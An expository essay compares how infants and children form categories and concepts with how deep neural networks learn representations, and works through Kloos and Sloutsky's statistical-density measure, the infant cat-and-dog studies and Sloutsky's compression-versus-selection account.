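# Learned Representations and Human Concepts: What Deep Networks Share with Children's Concept Formation

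## Categories, concepts and learned representations

Concept formation is how people come to group things and think about those groups. Developmental psychologists have studied it in infants and children for decades. Deep neural networks, the programs behind image recognition and chatbots, also come to group things, and researchers now compare them with people. The comparison bears on the practical question of when, if ever, it is right to say that an AI system understands a concept such as *dog* or *fairness*.

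Infants of three or four months can tell cats from dogs by their looks. The psychologists Kloos and Sloutsky (2008), in *What's Behind Different Kinds of Kinds*, describe the standard experiment. Infants see pictures of cats, then a new cat next to a dog. Because infants tend to look longer at what is new to them, a longer look at the dog is evidence that they have grouped the cats. Six trials with the first set of pictures are enough. An adult who has taken some physics has a very different kind of knowledge, such as that a planet in orbit is accelerating. The planet does not look like it is, and its speed may hardly change, but its direction changes all the time, and acceleration is any change in velocity, including direction. Kloos and Sloutsky pair the planet with a cat chasing a mouse. Both belong to the category of accelerated motion, and nothing else about either event matters for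 membership.

Infants who have seen pictures of cats treat dogs as a different category, but infants who have seen pictures of dogs include cats in the same category. *The role of bottom up processing in perceptual categorization* traces this asymmetry to the pictures, where the features of the cats fell largely inside the range covered by the dogs, but not the reverse. When the researchers picked images that reversed this relation, the infants' behavior reversed too, and when they picked images that removed it, the asymmetry disappeared. So the infants were responding to the distribution of features in the pictures, and they need not have had any prior idea of what a dog is.

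### What counts as a concept

A category is a set of distinguishable things that someone treats as equivalent. In *Concepts and Categorization*, Goldstone, Kersten and Carvalho distinguish the category *dog*, which is all the dogs in the world, from the concept *dog*, which is whatever psychological state signifies thoughts of dogs. They add that the equivalence is never total. A biologist treats whales and dogs as equivalent on questions of body temperature or the rearing of young, but on few others. A perceptual category is one whose members are grouped together because they look, sound or feel alike, such as the infant's category of cats.

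Psychologists agree less about *concept*. Vladimir Sloutsky and Wei Deng define concepts as lexicalized classes, or classes that have a word. *What we mean when we say semantic* (Reilly, Shain and colleagues, 2024), a glossary that 52 scholars from psychology, linguistics, neurology and philosophy wrote and then voted on, defines them much more broadly. It describes concepts as fairly stable units of knowledge in long-term memory that capture what things have in common and how they differ, and from which people build more complex thoughts. This definition received 98% endorsement. The accompanying discussion counts animals and preverbal infants as having concepts, because they respond without training to new members of a class. For example, nine-month-olds who find that a toy wails when they tip it will keep tipping it after it falls silent, and will tip new toys that share some of its properties,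 but not toys unlike it.

Disagreement continued after the vote. Marina Bedny, one of the 52, objected that the definition relies too heavily on sensory experience, since infants seem to have ideas of cause and agent that last into adulthood. The glossary also repeats an old complaint by George Miller and Philip Johnson-Laird that concepts "have a nasty way of being whatever a theorist needs them to be".

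The choice of definition decides some answers in advance when we compare children with machines. If a concept needs a word, the four-month-old has no concept of *cat*, and neither does a network that has only processed unlabelled photographs, however well it sorts them. A language model, which is trained entirely on words, meets that requirement almost automatically. On the broad definition, the infant may well qualify, the photograph network becomes a serious candidate, and there is no sharp moment at which a child passes from perceptual categories to concepts. A definition can also be implicit in an experimental method. Alessandroni and Rodríguez (2020), in *The development of categorisation and conceptual thinking in early childhood*, reviewed 281 studies of children up to two years old and sorted them into five families, including looking experiments, object sorting and tasks in which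 children touch objects in sequence. They did this partly to establish what counts as proof of a concept in each family.

A workable middle course is to reserve *concept* for a mental representation of a category that a person can name, reason with and apply on the basis of more than appearance. This keeps Sloutsky and Deng's requirement of a word and adds a requirement of use. The drawback is that it rules out concepts in preverbal infants by definition, when the disagreement with researchers who credit infants with an idea of *agent* is about more than terminology. Mandler, for example, argues in *Perceptual and Conceptual Processes in Infancy* that infants already categorize in two ways, one perceptual and one conceptual.

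### What a concept consists of

The oldest theory of concepts treats them as definitions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Classical Theory of Concepts* explains that a complex concept can be analyzed into conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient, as when a bachelor is defined as an unmarried man. In the 1950s Jerome Bruner and his colleagues studied how adults discover such rules by testing flash cards, and later work found that "white and square" is easier to learn than "white if and only if square". Everyday concepts are harder to define. Ludwig Wittgenstein's example was *game*, for which every proposed definition includes something that is not a game or excludes something that is. Even the definition of *bachelor* is imperfect, since few people would apply the word to the pope. People also contradict themselves from one occasion to the next about whether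 a borderline item belongs to a category. Rules do have some influence on how people categorize, though. Goldstone and colleagues report an experiment by Lance Rips in which people imagined a round object three inches across. They tended to judge it more similar to a quarter than to a pizza, but more likely to be a pizza, because quarters have a fixed size. In a later experiment that described the object in more detail, people chose the quarter for both judgments.

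Eleanor Rosch's work in the 1970s led to the prototype view, which holds that a concept is a summary of the features its members usually have. Its main evidence is typicality, or how good an example of a category people judge an item to be. A robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin is. Rosch and Carolyn Mervis could predict such ratings fairly well by counting how many of an item's properties other members of the category share. People are also quicker to confirm that a typical member belongs to the category. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, they generalize more readily from typical members too. People told that robins have more potassium in their blood than humans do are more willing to extend this to all birds than if they are told the same about penguins. But people also rate a triangle with three equal sides as more typical than a lopsided one, although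 *triangle* has a clear definition. Typicality effects alone therefore cannot show that a concept lacks a definition.

Exemplar theorists do without the summary. On their view a concept is the stored cases themselves, and a person classifies a new animal by its similarity to the remembered ones. In Robert Nosofsky's version, the support that an item *x* gets from category *A* is

S(x, A) = Σ exp(−c · d(x, a)),

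summed over the stored members *a*, where *d* is the distance between two items and *c* sets how fast similarity falls off. Close matches count for far more than distant ones. Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer got a similar effect by multiplying similarities across features. Suppose a match scores 1 and a mismatch 0.2, on four features. One exact copy in memory then contributes 1, while four cases that each differ on two features contribute 0.04 apiece, or 0.16 together. This arithmetic can account for a finding that looked like proof of prototypes. Michael Posner and Steven Keele taught people to classify distorted dot patterns, and afterwards people classified the undistorted originals, which they had never seen, better than they classified new distortions. But the original lies close to many stored distortions at once, so it collects a lot of support without anyone having computed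 an average. Exemplar models also predict that people do better on old distortions than on equally distant new ones, which a bare prototype does not. The price is storage: nobody plausibly keeps a separate record of every dog.

These views all leave out what the features mean, which theory theorists consider a serious omission. Gregory Murphy and Medin give the example of a man who jumps into a swimming pool fully clothed. We conclude that he is drunk because that would explain what he did, surely not because "jumps into pools clothed" is on a stored list of features of drunks. On the theory view, a concept is part of a body of causal knowledge. Susan Carey found that children judged a toy monkey to be more similar to a human than a worm is, but after hearing that humans have spleens, they were more likely to say that the worm had one than that the toy monkey did. Frank Keil told children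 about an animal that looks exactly like a raccoon but has a skunk's organs, skunk parents and skunk offspring. Older children were more likely to call it a skunk. Such judgments go "beyond appearance" and are hard to derive from similarity of looks alone. However, Murphy and Medin did not claim that theories could replace similarity altogether.

Researchers have tended to find support for the theory they already favored, partly because they choose their own materials. Goldstone and colleagues point out that categories built from simple rules favor rules, while categories full of odd exceptions favor stored exemplars. They conclude that people use several kinds of representation and switch between them. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science likewise reports that researchers once argued over prototypes, exemplars and theories but now accept that all three play a role. A network that reproduces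 human typicality ratings has therefore matched people on only one part of what a concept contains. The match does not show whether the network also understands how parentage bears on whether an animal is a skunk.

### What a network's representation is

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable parts. Numbers go in: for a photograph, the brightness and color of each pixel; for a text, codes that stand for words or pieces of words. They pass through a series of layers. A simple layer multiplies the incoming numbers by its *weights*, adds up the products and then bends the result slightly, for example by turning negative sums into zero. In symbols,

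h = f(Wx + b),

where *x* is the list of numbers coming in, *W* and *b* hold the weights, *f* is the bend and *h* is the list going out. That outgoing list, or vector, is the network's representation of the input at that layer. Researchers also call it an embedding. The same photograph has a different representation at every layer, so "the" representation of a dog in a network always depends on where someone has looked.

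A vector is also a point in space, so we can measure how close two things are. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, cos θ = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖). With made-up vectors of only two numbers, if *robin* is (3, 1), *sparrow* (2, 1) and *hammer* (−1, 3), robin and sparrow have a cosine of 0.99 and robin and hammer a cosine of 0. Many real word-embedding models use about 300 numbers per word, and *What we mean when we say semantic* notes that no single number corresponds to anything like color or disgust. Gary Lupyan and Evelina Fedorenko reply there that the dimensions don't need to be readable, since models with opaque dimensions capture human judgments of meaning very well. That is a fair point about prediction, but it doesn't settle what the numbers stand for. Closeness also depends on the space. In the glossary's example, knives and guns are far apart as kitchen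 implements but close together as weapons.

Psychologists infer mental representations from behavior, whereas engineers can print a network's vectors. This is convenient but can mislead. Goldstone and colleagues warn that a representation explains nothing without a process that operates on it, and the same applies to networks. A researcher may find that dogs and cats occupy separate regions at some layer, but if the later layers don't use the difference, it doesn't affect the network's behavior.

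The weights start out random, and at that stage the vectors reflect little beyond the raw similarity of the inputs. During training, the network produces an output, a formula scores how wrong it was, and an algorithm works out how the error *L* would change if each weight *w* were slightly larger. Every weight then moves a small step in the direction that reduces the error, w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w, where η is the step size. This cycle repeats an enormous number of times. The representations are a by-product of reducing the error rather than something written in by hand, so they depend heavily on what the designers count as an error.

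In training with labels, each photograph comes with a category name a person supplied, and the error is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave the right name. Using natural logarithms, the error is 0.69 at *p* = 0.5 and 0.11 at *p* = 0.9. Training tends to make the network's representations of pictures with the same label more similar, so a Chihuahua and a Great Dane move closer together if both are labeled "dog" and further apart if the labels are breeds. The thousand labels in the best-known version of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, include more than a hundred breeds of dog, a far finer division than any toddler makes.

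Training without labels takes its targets from the data. In one popular method, the program takes two random crops from the same photograph, and the error is high when their vectors are far apart or when the vectors of different photographs are close together. Another method hides patches of the image and scores the network on filling them in. Because the network isn't given the category of any image, this training is a more natural comparison than labeled training for an infant looking at pictures. But people still chose the photographs, and a designer who recolors the crops at random is in effect training the network to ignore color.

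Language models train mainly on next-word prediction. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns probabilities to the next word or piece of a word, and the error is again −log *p* for whatever actually followed. A network that favors "hammer" after "a robin is a kind of" has a large error if the next word is "bird". Words that appear in similar contexts tend to get similar vectors, an idea linguists had long before there were networks to test it on. The text is full of category names and plain statements about categories, such as that whales are mammals, so it would be odd to call this training free of labels even though nobody labels the text. Text alone doesn't show how a whale looks. Many current systems also train on images, and chatbots are trained further on example answers and on ratings of their own answers.

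### Four questions

Asking whether deep networks form concepts as children do runs together four questions, and they can have different answers:

- Do networks draw the same groupings as people, putting the same things together and keeping the same things apart?
- Do they give those groupings the same inner structure, with robins near the center of *bird* and penguins near the edge?
- Do they acquire them in the same way, from similar experience and in a similar order?
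- Can they use them as people do, to infer, to explain and to overrule appearances?

A network could separate birds from fish without error and still represent every bird as equally typical. If its groupings and typicality ratings matched those of adults after training on a million labelled photographs, the match would tell us little about an infant who needed six trials and no labels. It would also tell us almost nothing about how the network uses its categories. Keil's raccoon with skunk parents looks like a raccoon, so a good similarity measure should place it among the raccoons. To find out whether a network would classify it as a skunk and predict that its offspring would be skunks too, researchers have to test the network on both questions and vary the story.

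## Dense and sparse categories

Kloos and Sloutsky start from a paradox about learning. Young infants can learn the category *cat*, which nobody has managed to define, by looking at pictures for a minute and a half. Adults in experiments by Bruner and his colleagues had to learn categories with clear definitions, such as all the items with green circles, and the experimenters told them after every guess whether they were right. The adults still found some of these categories hard to learn.

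Kloos and Sloutsky explain the difference by statistical density, the share of the variation among items that is relevant to membership in a category. *Dog* is a dense category. Dogs have a certain range of shapes and sizes, four legs, a tail and a bark, so almost anything a learner notices about a dog helps to identify it. In a sparse category, such as accelerated motion, almost everything a learner notices is irrelevant. Kloos and Sloutsky predict that people can learn dense categories just by seeing members, but need help with sparse ones. Familiarity doesn't explain the difference, because infants also learn categories of made-up patterns. The infants' categories don't have simpler rules either, since any rule for telling cats from other animals must be more complicated than one about green circles.

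### The infant studies

Quinn, Eimas and Rosenkrantz (1993) showed each infant 12 photographs of either cats or dogs, two at a time, and found that the infants' *cat* category excluded dogs but their *dog* category included cats. Mareschal, Quinn and French (2000) describe the control tests in *A Connectionist Account of Asymmetric Category Learning in Early Infancy*. The infants did not like dogs better than cats, and after seeing either animal they preferred to look at a bird. They could also tell individual cats apart, and individual dogs.

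Infants don't see 12 cats in a row outside the laboratory, so Mareschal and colleagues tested 48 infants with mixed sets of cats and dogs. Infants who saw eight cats and four dogs then spent 58% of their looking time on a new dog rather than a new cat. After eight dogs and four cats, infants spent 48% of it on the new cat, no different from chance. The asymmetry therefore persisted with mixed sets. With the specially chosen pictures in *The role of bottom up processing in perceptual categorization*, the reliable preferences ranged from 61% to 73%.

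These preferences are fairly modest, which makes the paradox less sharp than it sounds. We would say that an adult who sorted 61% of items correctly had learned very little. An infant, however, might notice that the dog is different every time and still glance at the cat. Looking times measure interest, not accuracy, so we have no common scale for saying that the infants did better than the adults.

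*Speech Facilitates the Categorization of Motions in 9-Month-Old Infants* argues that researchers should use a stricter looking test than the usual one, checking whether infants find a new cat as uninteresting as a cat they have already seen. Perry (2015), in *To have and to hold*, points out that the asymmetry seems to be evidence both that these infants already have a category of cats and that they don't. She concludes that the study is informative about how infants form categories, but not about what they knew beforehand. This is compatible with Kloos and Sloutsky's account, because density also describes a set of items and not what the learner brings to it.

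### Calculating density

The calculation uses entropy, a measure of unpredictability from information theory. If a feature takes its different values with probabilities *p*, its entropy in bits is

h = −Σ p log₂ p.

When every item is black, color has an entropy of 0. When half are black and half are white, it has an entropy of 1 bit, the most that a two-valued feature can have. A pair of features, such as color and shape, can come in four combinations, and if all four are equally common the pair has an entropy of 2 bits. Density is then

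D = 1 − H(within) / H(between),

where H(within) is the entropy among members of the category, and H(between) is the entropy of members and non-members taken together. If the members are all alike, H(within) is 0 and the density is 1. If the members vary just as much as the whole set does, the density is 0.

Both totals add up the entropies of single features and of pairs of features. Kloos and Sloutsky include pairs because sometimes only a combination matters, but they leave out combinations of three or more, which they assume people don't notice spontaneously. Each feature's entropy gets an attention weight of 1, and each pair's gets 0.5. The 0.5 comes from a small test in which 16 adults looked at members and non-members side by side and tried to state the rule. They got it right 81% of the time when the rule concerned one feature and 42% when it concerned a pair.

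Suppose that the members are white circles and the non-members are black squares, in equal numbers. Nothing varies among the members, so H(within) = 0. In the whole set, color has 1 bit and shape has 1 bit. The pair takes only two forms, white circle and black square, so it has 1 bit as well, which the weight reduces to 0.5. That makes H(between) = 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5, and

D = 1 − 0/2.5 = 1.00.

Now suppose that the members are white circles and black squares, while the non-members are black circles and white squares. Half of the members are white and half are circles, so the two features contribute 2 bits. The pair takes two of its four possible forms, for 1 bit, or 0.5 after weighting, and H(within) = 2.5. In the whole set the features again contribute 2 bits. But here all four combinations are equally common, so the pair has 2 bits, or 1 after weighting, and H(between) = 3. Therefore

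D = 1 − 2.5/3 = 0.17.

Neither color nor shape alone helps to pick out the members of this category. Only their combination does, and it accounts for a small part of the total variation.

The weights are supposed to explain how anyone learns a sparse category. A learner can pick up a dense category by paying a little attention to each of its many features, but learning a sparse one requires something to direct attention to the feature that matters. The formula can represent this, since "white things" has a density of 1 if a learner gives color all the weight, no matter how much the white things differ in other ways. But Kloos and Sloutsky keep the weights at 1 and 0.5 in all their published calculations, so their densities describe a learner who attends to every feature equally.

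### Learning about Ziblets

For their first experiment, Kloos and Sloutsky drew cartoon creatures that differed in six features. Sixty adults had to learn which ones were "Ziblets". In the dense version, all Ziblets had short tails, short wings, few buttons, few fingers, light bodies and light antennas, and the other creatures had the opposite of each (D = 1.00). In the sparse version, Ziblets had short tails, the others had long ones, and the remaining five features varied at random (D = 0.17). Some participants looked through 16 Ziblets at their own pace. Others saw no creatures during training but read the rule, which for the sparse category was that Ziblets have a short tail. Everyone then sorted 32 creatures. The score was the proportion of Ziblets they accepted minus the proportion of other creatures they wrongly accepted, so guessing would give about 0 and perfect sorting 1.

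The adults learned the dense category better from examples than from the rule, and the sparse category better from the rule. Forty-nine children aged four and five showed the same reversal. The children who only looked at sparse Ziblets did no better than guessing, while those who heard the rule learned to sort by it. Kloos and Sloutsky attribute this to young children's difficulty controlling their attention. But the adults scored above zero on the sparse category from examples alone, so this experiment doesn't show that sparse categories require instruction at every age.

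Kloos and Sloutsky call the rule condition "supervised" and the examples condition "unsupervised", which can mislead readers who know the terms from machine learning. The experiment compares learning from a rule with learning from examples, rather than learning with and without labels. A network in supervised training gets labelled examples, whereas the supervised group got a rule and no examples. The "unsupervised" group knew that all 16 creatures were Ziblets, which is more than a network gets from unlabelled photographs.

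Children can also learn a category with much less help than a rule. In *Sparse labels, no problems*, LaTourrette and Waxman showed two-year-olds six members of a new category. The children failed to learn it when nobody named the objects, but naming just the first two worked as well as naming all six. Naming only the last two didn't work. Hearing a name early may lead a child to look for what the later objects have in common, even though the name doesn't identify it.

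People could learn to recognize dense Ziblets by one feature alone, such as the tail. Kloos and Sloutsky tested this with 22 adults and 18 children, who learned the dense category from examples and then sorted altered creatures, such as a Ziblet with the tail of a non-Ziblet. Anyone relying on the tail should have sorted these creatures by it as consistently as they sorted normal ones. But people were much less consistent on the altered creatures, even when judged by whichever feature each person seemed to follow most. For most of the swapped features, people tended to sort by the rest of the body instead. Both age groups had apparently learned the overall pattern.

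Dense Ziblets also resemble one another more than they resemble other creatures, so resemblance, rather than density, might have explained the first experiment's results. In the second experiment, Kloos and Sloutsky therefore defined a dense category by combinations of features. Dark Ziblets had dark antennas and long wings, and light ones had light antennas and short wings. They calculated the category's density as 0.39. A separate group of 19 adults rated two Ziblets as about as similar to each other (5.27 on a nine-point scale) as a Ziblet and a non-Ziblet (5.00). Sixty new adults still learned this category better from examples than from the rule. In the sparse category, a Ziblet had fewer buttons than tails and fingers combined, which is hard to notice, and adults who saw only examples didn't learn it.

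Kloos and Sloutsky also tried simpler rules, in case the original dense rule was too long to remember and the sparse rule too strange to discover. People given a shorter description of the dense category still did no better than people who had only seen examples (average scores of 0.63 and 0.68). In a simpler sparse category, creatures with many fingers had many buttons and those with few fingers had few buttons (D = 0.03). Adults scored 0.58 from the rule and 0.11 from examples. Sixty children showed the same pattern as adults on the original pair of categories, but the researchers excluded another 28 who failed a basic attention check, so these results come from the more attentive children.

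### Density and accuracy

The third experiment tested density more directly, on 224 adults. They looked at 16 "poisonous" creatures and then had to distinguish them from harmless ones. The creatures consisted of 1, 3, 5, 7 or 10 colored shapes, and either all of the colors or only some of them mattered. This gave 15 conditions. The table shows the average score in each, with the density in brackets.

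| Relevant shapes | 10 shapes | 7 shapes | 5 shapes | 3 shapes | 1 shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.86 (1.00) | | | | |
| 7 | 0.59 (0.70) | 0.94 (1.00) | | | |
| 5 | 0.31 (0.50) | 0.53 (0.71) | 0.81 (1.00) | | |
| 3 | 0.31 (0.30) | 0.53 (0.43) | 0.52 (0.60) | 0.93 (1.00) | |
| 1 | 0.19 (0.10) | 0.22 (0.14) | 0.44 (0.20) | 0.41 (0.33) | 0.92 (1.00) |

With one relevant color, the score was 0.92 when there was nothing else to look at, but only 0.19 when nine other shapes also varied. Kloos and Sloutsky report that density explains 88% of the variance in accuracy. Once they controlled for density, neither the number of relevant shapes nor the total number of shapes made a significant difference.

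The overall relationship is strong, but the 88% figure overstates how exact it is, partly because it is based on the 15 condition averages, which smooth out differences between people. The statistics for individual participants imply that density and the two counts together explain about 41% of the variance. Five of the conditions are also extreme cases in which every shape was relevant and nearly everyone did well. Among the other ten averages, density explains a little under two thirds of the variance and clearly mispredicts some of them. For example, people did better with one relevant shape out of five (0.44) than with five out of ten (0.31), though the second category is much denser.

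### How much the formula adds

For all its entropies, the formula gives the plain share of relevant features in Experiments 1 and 3. One feature out of six gives 0.17, and five out of ten give 0.50. The pairs drop out because of the way Kloos and Sloutsky count them in an appendix. Take a category with *M* features, of which *n* are irrelevant. Among the members, each irrelevant feature contributes 1 bit of its own and 1 bit to each of the *M* − 1 pairs it belongs to. If *w* is the weight of a pair,

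H(within) = n + w · n(M − 1) = n[1 + w(M − 1)].

In the whole set, the appendix lets all *M* features do the same, so

H(between) = M + w · M(M − 1) = M[1 + w(M − 1)].

The expression in square brackets cancels, and D = 1 − n/M. The weight of 0.5 makes no difference, and neither would any other.

The cancellation depends on counting every pair in the whole set at the full 2 bits, but relevant features go together. If short tails always come with short wings, that pair takes two forms rather than four and has 1 bit, which is how the white circles and black squares were counted above. Doing the same here would give five out of ten a density of 0.45 instead of 0.50, which doesn't change the order of the conditions in Experiment 3. The change is larger for the dense category of combinations in Experiment 2, whose density falls from 0.39 to about 0.25 if we count the pairs from the published table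 of its features.

Experiments 1 and 3 therefore support the claim that people learn more from examples when more of what they see is relevant. A better test of the full formula is the set of six category types that Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins studied in 1961, using items that differed in size, color and shape. Type I depends on one feature and has a density of 0.33. Type II depends on a pair of features and has a density of 0.08. Types III, IV and V are roughly rules with exceptions and have densities of 0.19, 0.22 and 0.11. Type VI depends on all three features together and has a density of 0. Density therefore ranks Type II next to last, but people who learn with feedback find it easier than Types III, IV and V. Nosofsky, Gluck and colleagues (1994) replicated this order in *Comparing modes of rule-based classification learning*.

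Kloos and Sloutsky can reply that density predicts learning *without* supervision, and feedback is a form of supervision. They cite work by Bradley Love in which categories that are hard to learn with feedback were easier for people who learned without it. This defense is fair, but it doesn't fully explain the original paradox, which was partly about adults who did get feedback. Those adults' learning seems to depend on how easily they can find and state a rule.

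Density also leaves out how often a learner sees the examples. Entropy depends only on proportions, so showing the same set of pictures ten times doesn't change it. In *The Effects of Frequency, Variability, and Co-occurrence on Category Formation*, Plebanek and James exposed 17 adults to 32 categories of invented symbols. The participants were better at recognizing categories whose examples had appeared more often, but how much the examples varied made no reliable difference.

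### Choosing the features

Kloos and Sloutsky think people can learn a dense category without knowing in advance which features matter, because it has so many useful features that almost any of them will do. Murphy and Medin had argued that learners need this knowledge, for instance that being white has nothing to do with being a refrigerator. Kloos and Sloutsky's argument is a good one for learners, but researchers still have to decide what the features are before they can calculate a category's density. This is easy with Ziblets, which Kloos and Sloutsky drew themselves, but not with real animals.

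The pictures shown to the infants illustrate how much a category's density depends on the choice. Mareschal and colleagues published ten measurements of each of the 18 cats and 18 dogs, including the length of the nose, ears and legs. The formula needs two-valued features. If we divide each measurement at its median and, for simplicity, ignore the pairs, *cat* has a density between 0.1 and 0.2 when the contrast is *dog*. It is then about as sparse as the short-tailed Ziblets, which four- and five-year-olds could not learn from examples, yet four-month-old infants learned *cat* from 12 pictures.

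This rough calculation surely underestimates the density. Dividing a measurement in two discards a lot of information. For example, the cats' noses were narrower than the dogs' on average, but they also varied much less, with a standard deviation of 0.07 against 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. The ten measurements also leave out most of the animal's outline, and *Perceptual categorization of cat and dog silhouettes by 3- to 4-month-old infants* (2001) found that infants can separate cats from dogs by silhouette. With a longer list of features, *cat* might well be dense. But Mareschal and colleagues admit that it's hard to say which features the infants used, and Mermillod et al. (2013) argue that the model they built on these measurements is a better model of older infants. Calling *cat* dense because infants learn it easily would make the explanation circular.

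A category's density also depends on what it is compared with, so *cat* has a different density relative to dogs than to chairs. Kloos and Sloutsky suggest that everyday categories such as *bird* are denser than broad ones such as *animal*, so infants should find the everyday ones easier to learn. In a study by Quinn and Johnson that Alessandroni and Rodríguez describe, two-month-olds who had seen various mammals treated furniture as something new, but those who had seen cats showed no reliable preference for a dog, a rabbit or an elephant over another cat. Infants formed the broad category first, but this need not count against the density account, because mammals differ from furniture in nearly every visible way, while cats differ from rabbits in far fewer.

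*Hands-On Exploration of Cubes' Floating and Sinking Benefits Children's Subsequent Buoyancy Predictions* treats scientific concepts as sparse categories and suggests that teachers make them denser by giving children materials that differ in fewer irrelevant ways. Teachers can do this with cubes because they know which features are irrelevant, but it would be much harder with *fairness*, which has no agreed list of features.

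## Sloutsky's account of how perceptual categories become concepts

Density helps to explain why infants learn *cat* so easily, but not how a child who can tell cats from dogs comes to know that cats have hearts, or acquires a concept of love. Sloutsky (2010), in *Mechanisms of Cognitive Development*, proposes a four-part explanation. First, categories range in structure from dense to sparse. Second, people learn dense categories mainly by compression, which keeps the features that recur, and sparse categories mainly by selection, which shifts attention to the few features that matter. Third, the brain areas needed for selection mature late, so young children depend on compression. Fourth, perceptual categories gradually develop into concepts as selection matures and children learn words.

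Sloutsky offers this account as an alternative to theories in which children are born with some knowledge of particular subjects. He sees no fundamental divide between learning a category and acquiring a concept. A concept adds a word and some properties that people have to infer, such as that a cat has a cat's insides and mates only with cats. Sparse concepts are the hardest to acquire. One of his examples is exponential growth, which is the only important thing that a growing population of fish in a pond and the interest in a bank account have in common.

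### Compression and selection

An infant who looks at a cat sees its shape, fur, posture and perhaps a torn ear. In compression-based learning, her brain keeps only part of this. Each new cat strengthens her representation of the features that cats share, while a feature she sees only once, such as the torn ear, drops out. After seeing enough cats, she has a reduced but still perceptual representation of them. Nobody needs to tell her which animals are cats or what to look for. Older children can learn in a similar way. *School-Aged Children Learn Novel Categories on the Basis of Distributional Information* reports that children grouped unfamiliar objects differently depending on which ones had clustered together in what they saw beforehand, even though nobody labeled the objects.

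It is less obvious why compression should fail on sparse categories. A short tail was the only feature that all of Kloos and Sloutsky's sparse Ziblets shared, so a perfect filter would have kept it and discarded the rest. Sloutsky argues that one constant feature is a weak signal among so much variation, so compression would take extremely long to learn it or would never succeed. He accepts that compression can find a single relevant feature when little else varies. This is plausible, but he doesn't specify how strong the signal has to be, so we can't use his account to predict how many short-tailed Ziblets a four-year-old would need to see.

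Selection-based learning makes use of mistakes. The learner guesses, finds out whether the guess was right, and shifts attention toward the features that would have led to fewer errors. Exemplar models have a standard way of describing this, which is to give each feature *k* an attention weight *w* when calculating the distance between two items:

d(x, a) = Σ wₖ |xₖ − aₖ|.

Suppose creatures have six features, each with a value of 0 or 1, and the learner's attention weights add up to 1. If the learner attends to all features equally, two Ziblets that both have short tails but differ in four other features are 4/6, or 0.67, apart. A Ziblet and a non-Ziblet that differ only in the tail are 1/6, or 0.17, apart, so the non-Ziblet seems to be the better match. If the learner moves all the weight to the tail, the two distances become 0 and 1, and the other Ziblet becomes the better match.

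Selection suits sparse categories because it is easier to shift attention to one feature than to several. However, people learn less about the features they ignore. Sloutsky describes an experiment in which Hoffman and Rehder taught people to tell category A from B and then C from D. The same two features were useful both times. A third feature had one value throughout A and B and another throughout C and D, so it didn't help in either task. Then people had to tell A from C, for which they needed the third feature. Those who had learned by classifying items had more difficulty than those who had learned by filling in a missing feature, presumably because classifying had led them to stop looking at the third feature.

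Researchers disagree about which kind of learning people try first. Gregory Ashby and his colleagues, who developed an influential theory of two competing systems, think adults begin by looking for rules. Sloutsky suggests that adults start with rules when they get instructions or feedback and otherwise rely on compression. He thinks young children rely on compression by default.

### Brain systems and their maturing

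Sloutsky assigns the two kinds of learning to two circuits, both of which pass through the caudate nucleus, a structure deep in the brain. The compression circuit runs from the inferotemporal cortex, an area involved in recognizing objects by sight, to the tail of the caudate. Many cortical neurons connect to each caudate neuron there, so detail is lost. The selection circuit runs from the prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate cortex to the head of the caudate. These two cortical areas support executive function, which includes holding information in mind, switching between tasks and ignoring distractions.

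Some of the best evidence for the prefrontal part comes from patients with prefrontal damage. They can cope when a rule reverses and green things need button 2 instead of button 1. They have much more trouble when color stops mattering and they have to attend to size instead. So their difficulty is more in moving attention to a new feature than in giving up an old response. Patients with Parkinson's disease have trouble with both kinds of learning, but Sloutsky notes that the disease often affects both circuits, so it can't be used to separate them.

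Brain scans support a frontal contribution to rules more clearly than they support the two separate circuits Sloutsky proposes. Nomura and colleagues scanned people who were learning to classify striped patterns. When only the width of the stripes mattered, activity was higher in the anterior cingulate and a frontal area. When width and tilt both mattered, activity was higher in both the head and the tail of the caudate, although Sloutsky's scheme assigns the head to selection.

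Compression also differs from the system that neuroscientists usually contrast with rule learning. *Category learning difficulties in ADHD across modalities and multiple learning systems* (2025) describes the current form of Ashby's framework, in which the implicit system learns by reinforcement. With the help of the chemical messenger dopamine, it links what a person sees to a response. Infants who look at pictures of cats make no response that anyone rewards. Evidence that adults have an implicit system of this kind is therefore only indirect evidence that infants can learn from exposure alone, and the argument that they can must rest mainly on the infant studies.

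The evidence for the claim about timing is stronger. By six weeks of age, neurons in a monkey's inferotemporal cortex respond much as an adult monkey's do. The human prefrontal cortex keeps developing well into adolescence. Sloutsky therefore predicts that the ability to learn dense categories should change little after early childhood, while the ability to learn sparse ones should improve a lot. Consistent with this, Kloos and Sloutsky found that four- and five-year-olds given only examples learned the densest category as well as adults did but did worse than adults on the sparser ones.

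Another experiment by Sloutsky and Anna Fisher shows how compression could be mistaken for selection. Five-year-olds had to find a prize hidden behind one of two objects. When the objects appeared on a yellow background in the upper right of the screen, the prize was behind the one that matched a target in shape. When they appeared on a green background in the lower left, it was behind the one that matched in color. The children learned to go by shape in one setting and by color in the other, which looks like deliberate control of attention. But they did much worse when fewer cues distinguished the settings, even though having fewer cues should have made the rule simpler to state. They also failed when the experimenters just told them to go by color or by shape. Sloutsky concludes that they had learned a dense pattern of things that go together.

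### Words and the concept of love

The fourth part describes how these pieces combine over childhood. Infants start with perceptual categories. They then learn to connect sights with sounds, so that barking becomes part of *dog*, which makes it possible to learn words. Sloutsky suspects that children's first nouns mostly name dense categories they already have, though he says nobody has tested this.

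At first, words may even interfere with learning. Sloutsky and Christopher Robinson repeatedly showed infants a pattern of three shapes while playing a spoken word. Ten-month-olds noticed when the word changed but not when the pattern did. Sixteen-month-olds noticed both changes. In another of their studies, infants of eight and twelve months learned categories better in silence than when they heard a word or another sound with each picture. The two-year-olds in LaTourrette and Waxman's study, by contrast, needed to hear a name to learn the category. The effect of a word seems to depend a lot on the child's age, and perhaps on the task.

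Once a child knows the word *dog*, people can tell her things about dogs that she can't see, such as that they have hearts. Sloutsky proposes that such facts then count toward similarity along with the visible features. A dog and a rose look nothing alike, but a child who has learned that both are alive has some basis for grouping them. He thinks this is how people get from *cat* to *animal* and *living thing*. He holds that for young children the word is just one more feature that makes two things seem alike, and that it becomes a marker of the category only later. Other researchers dispute this.

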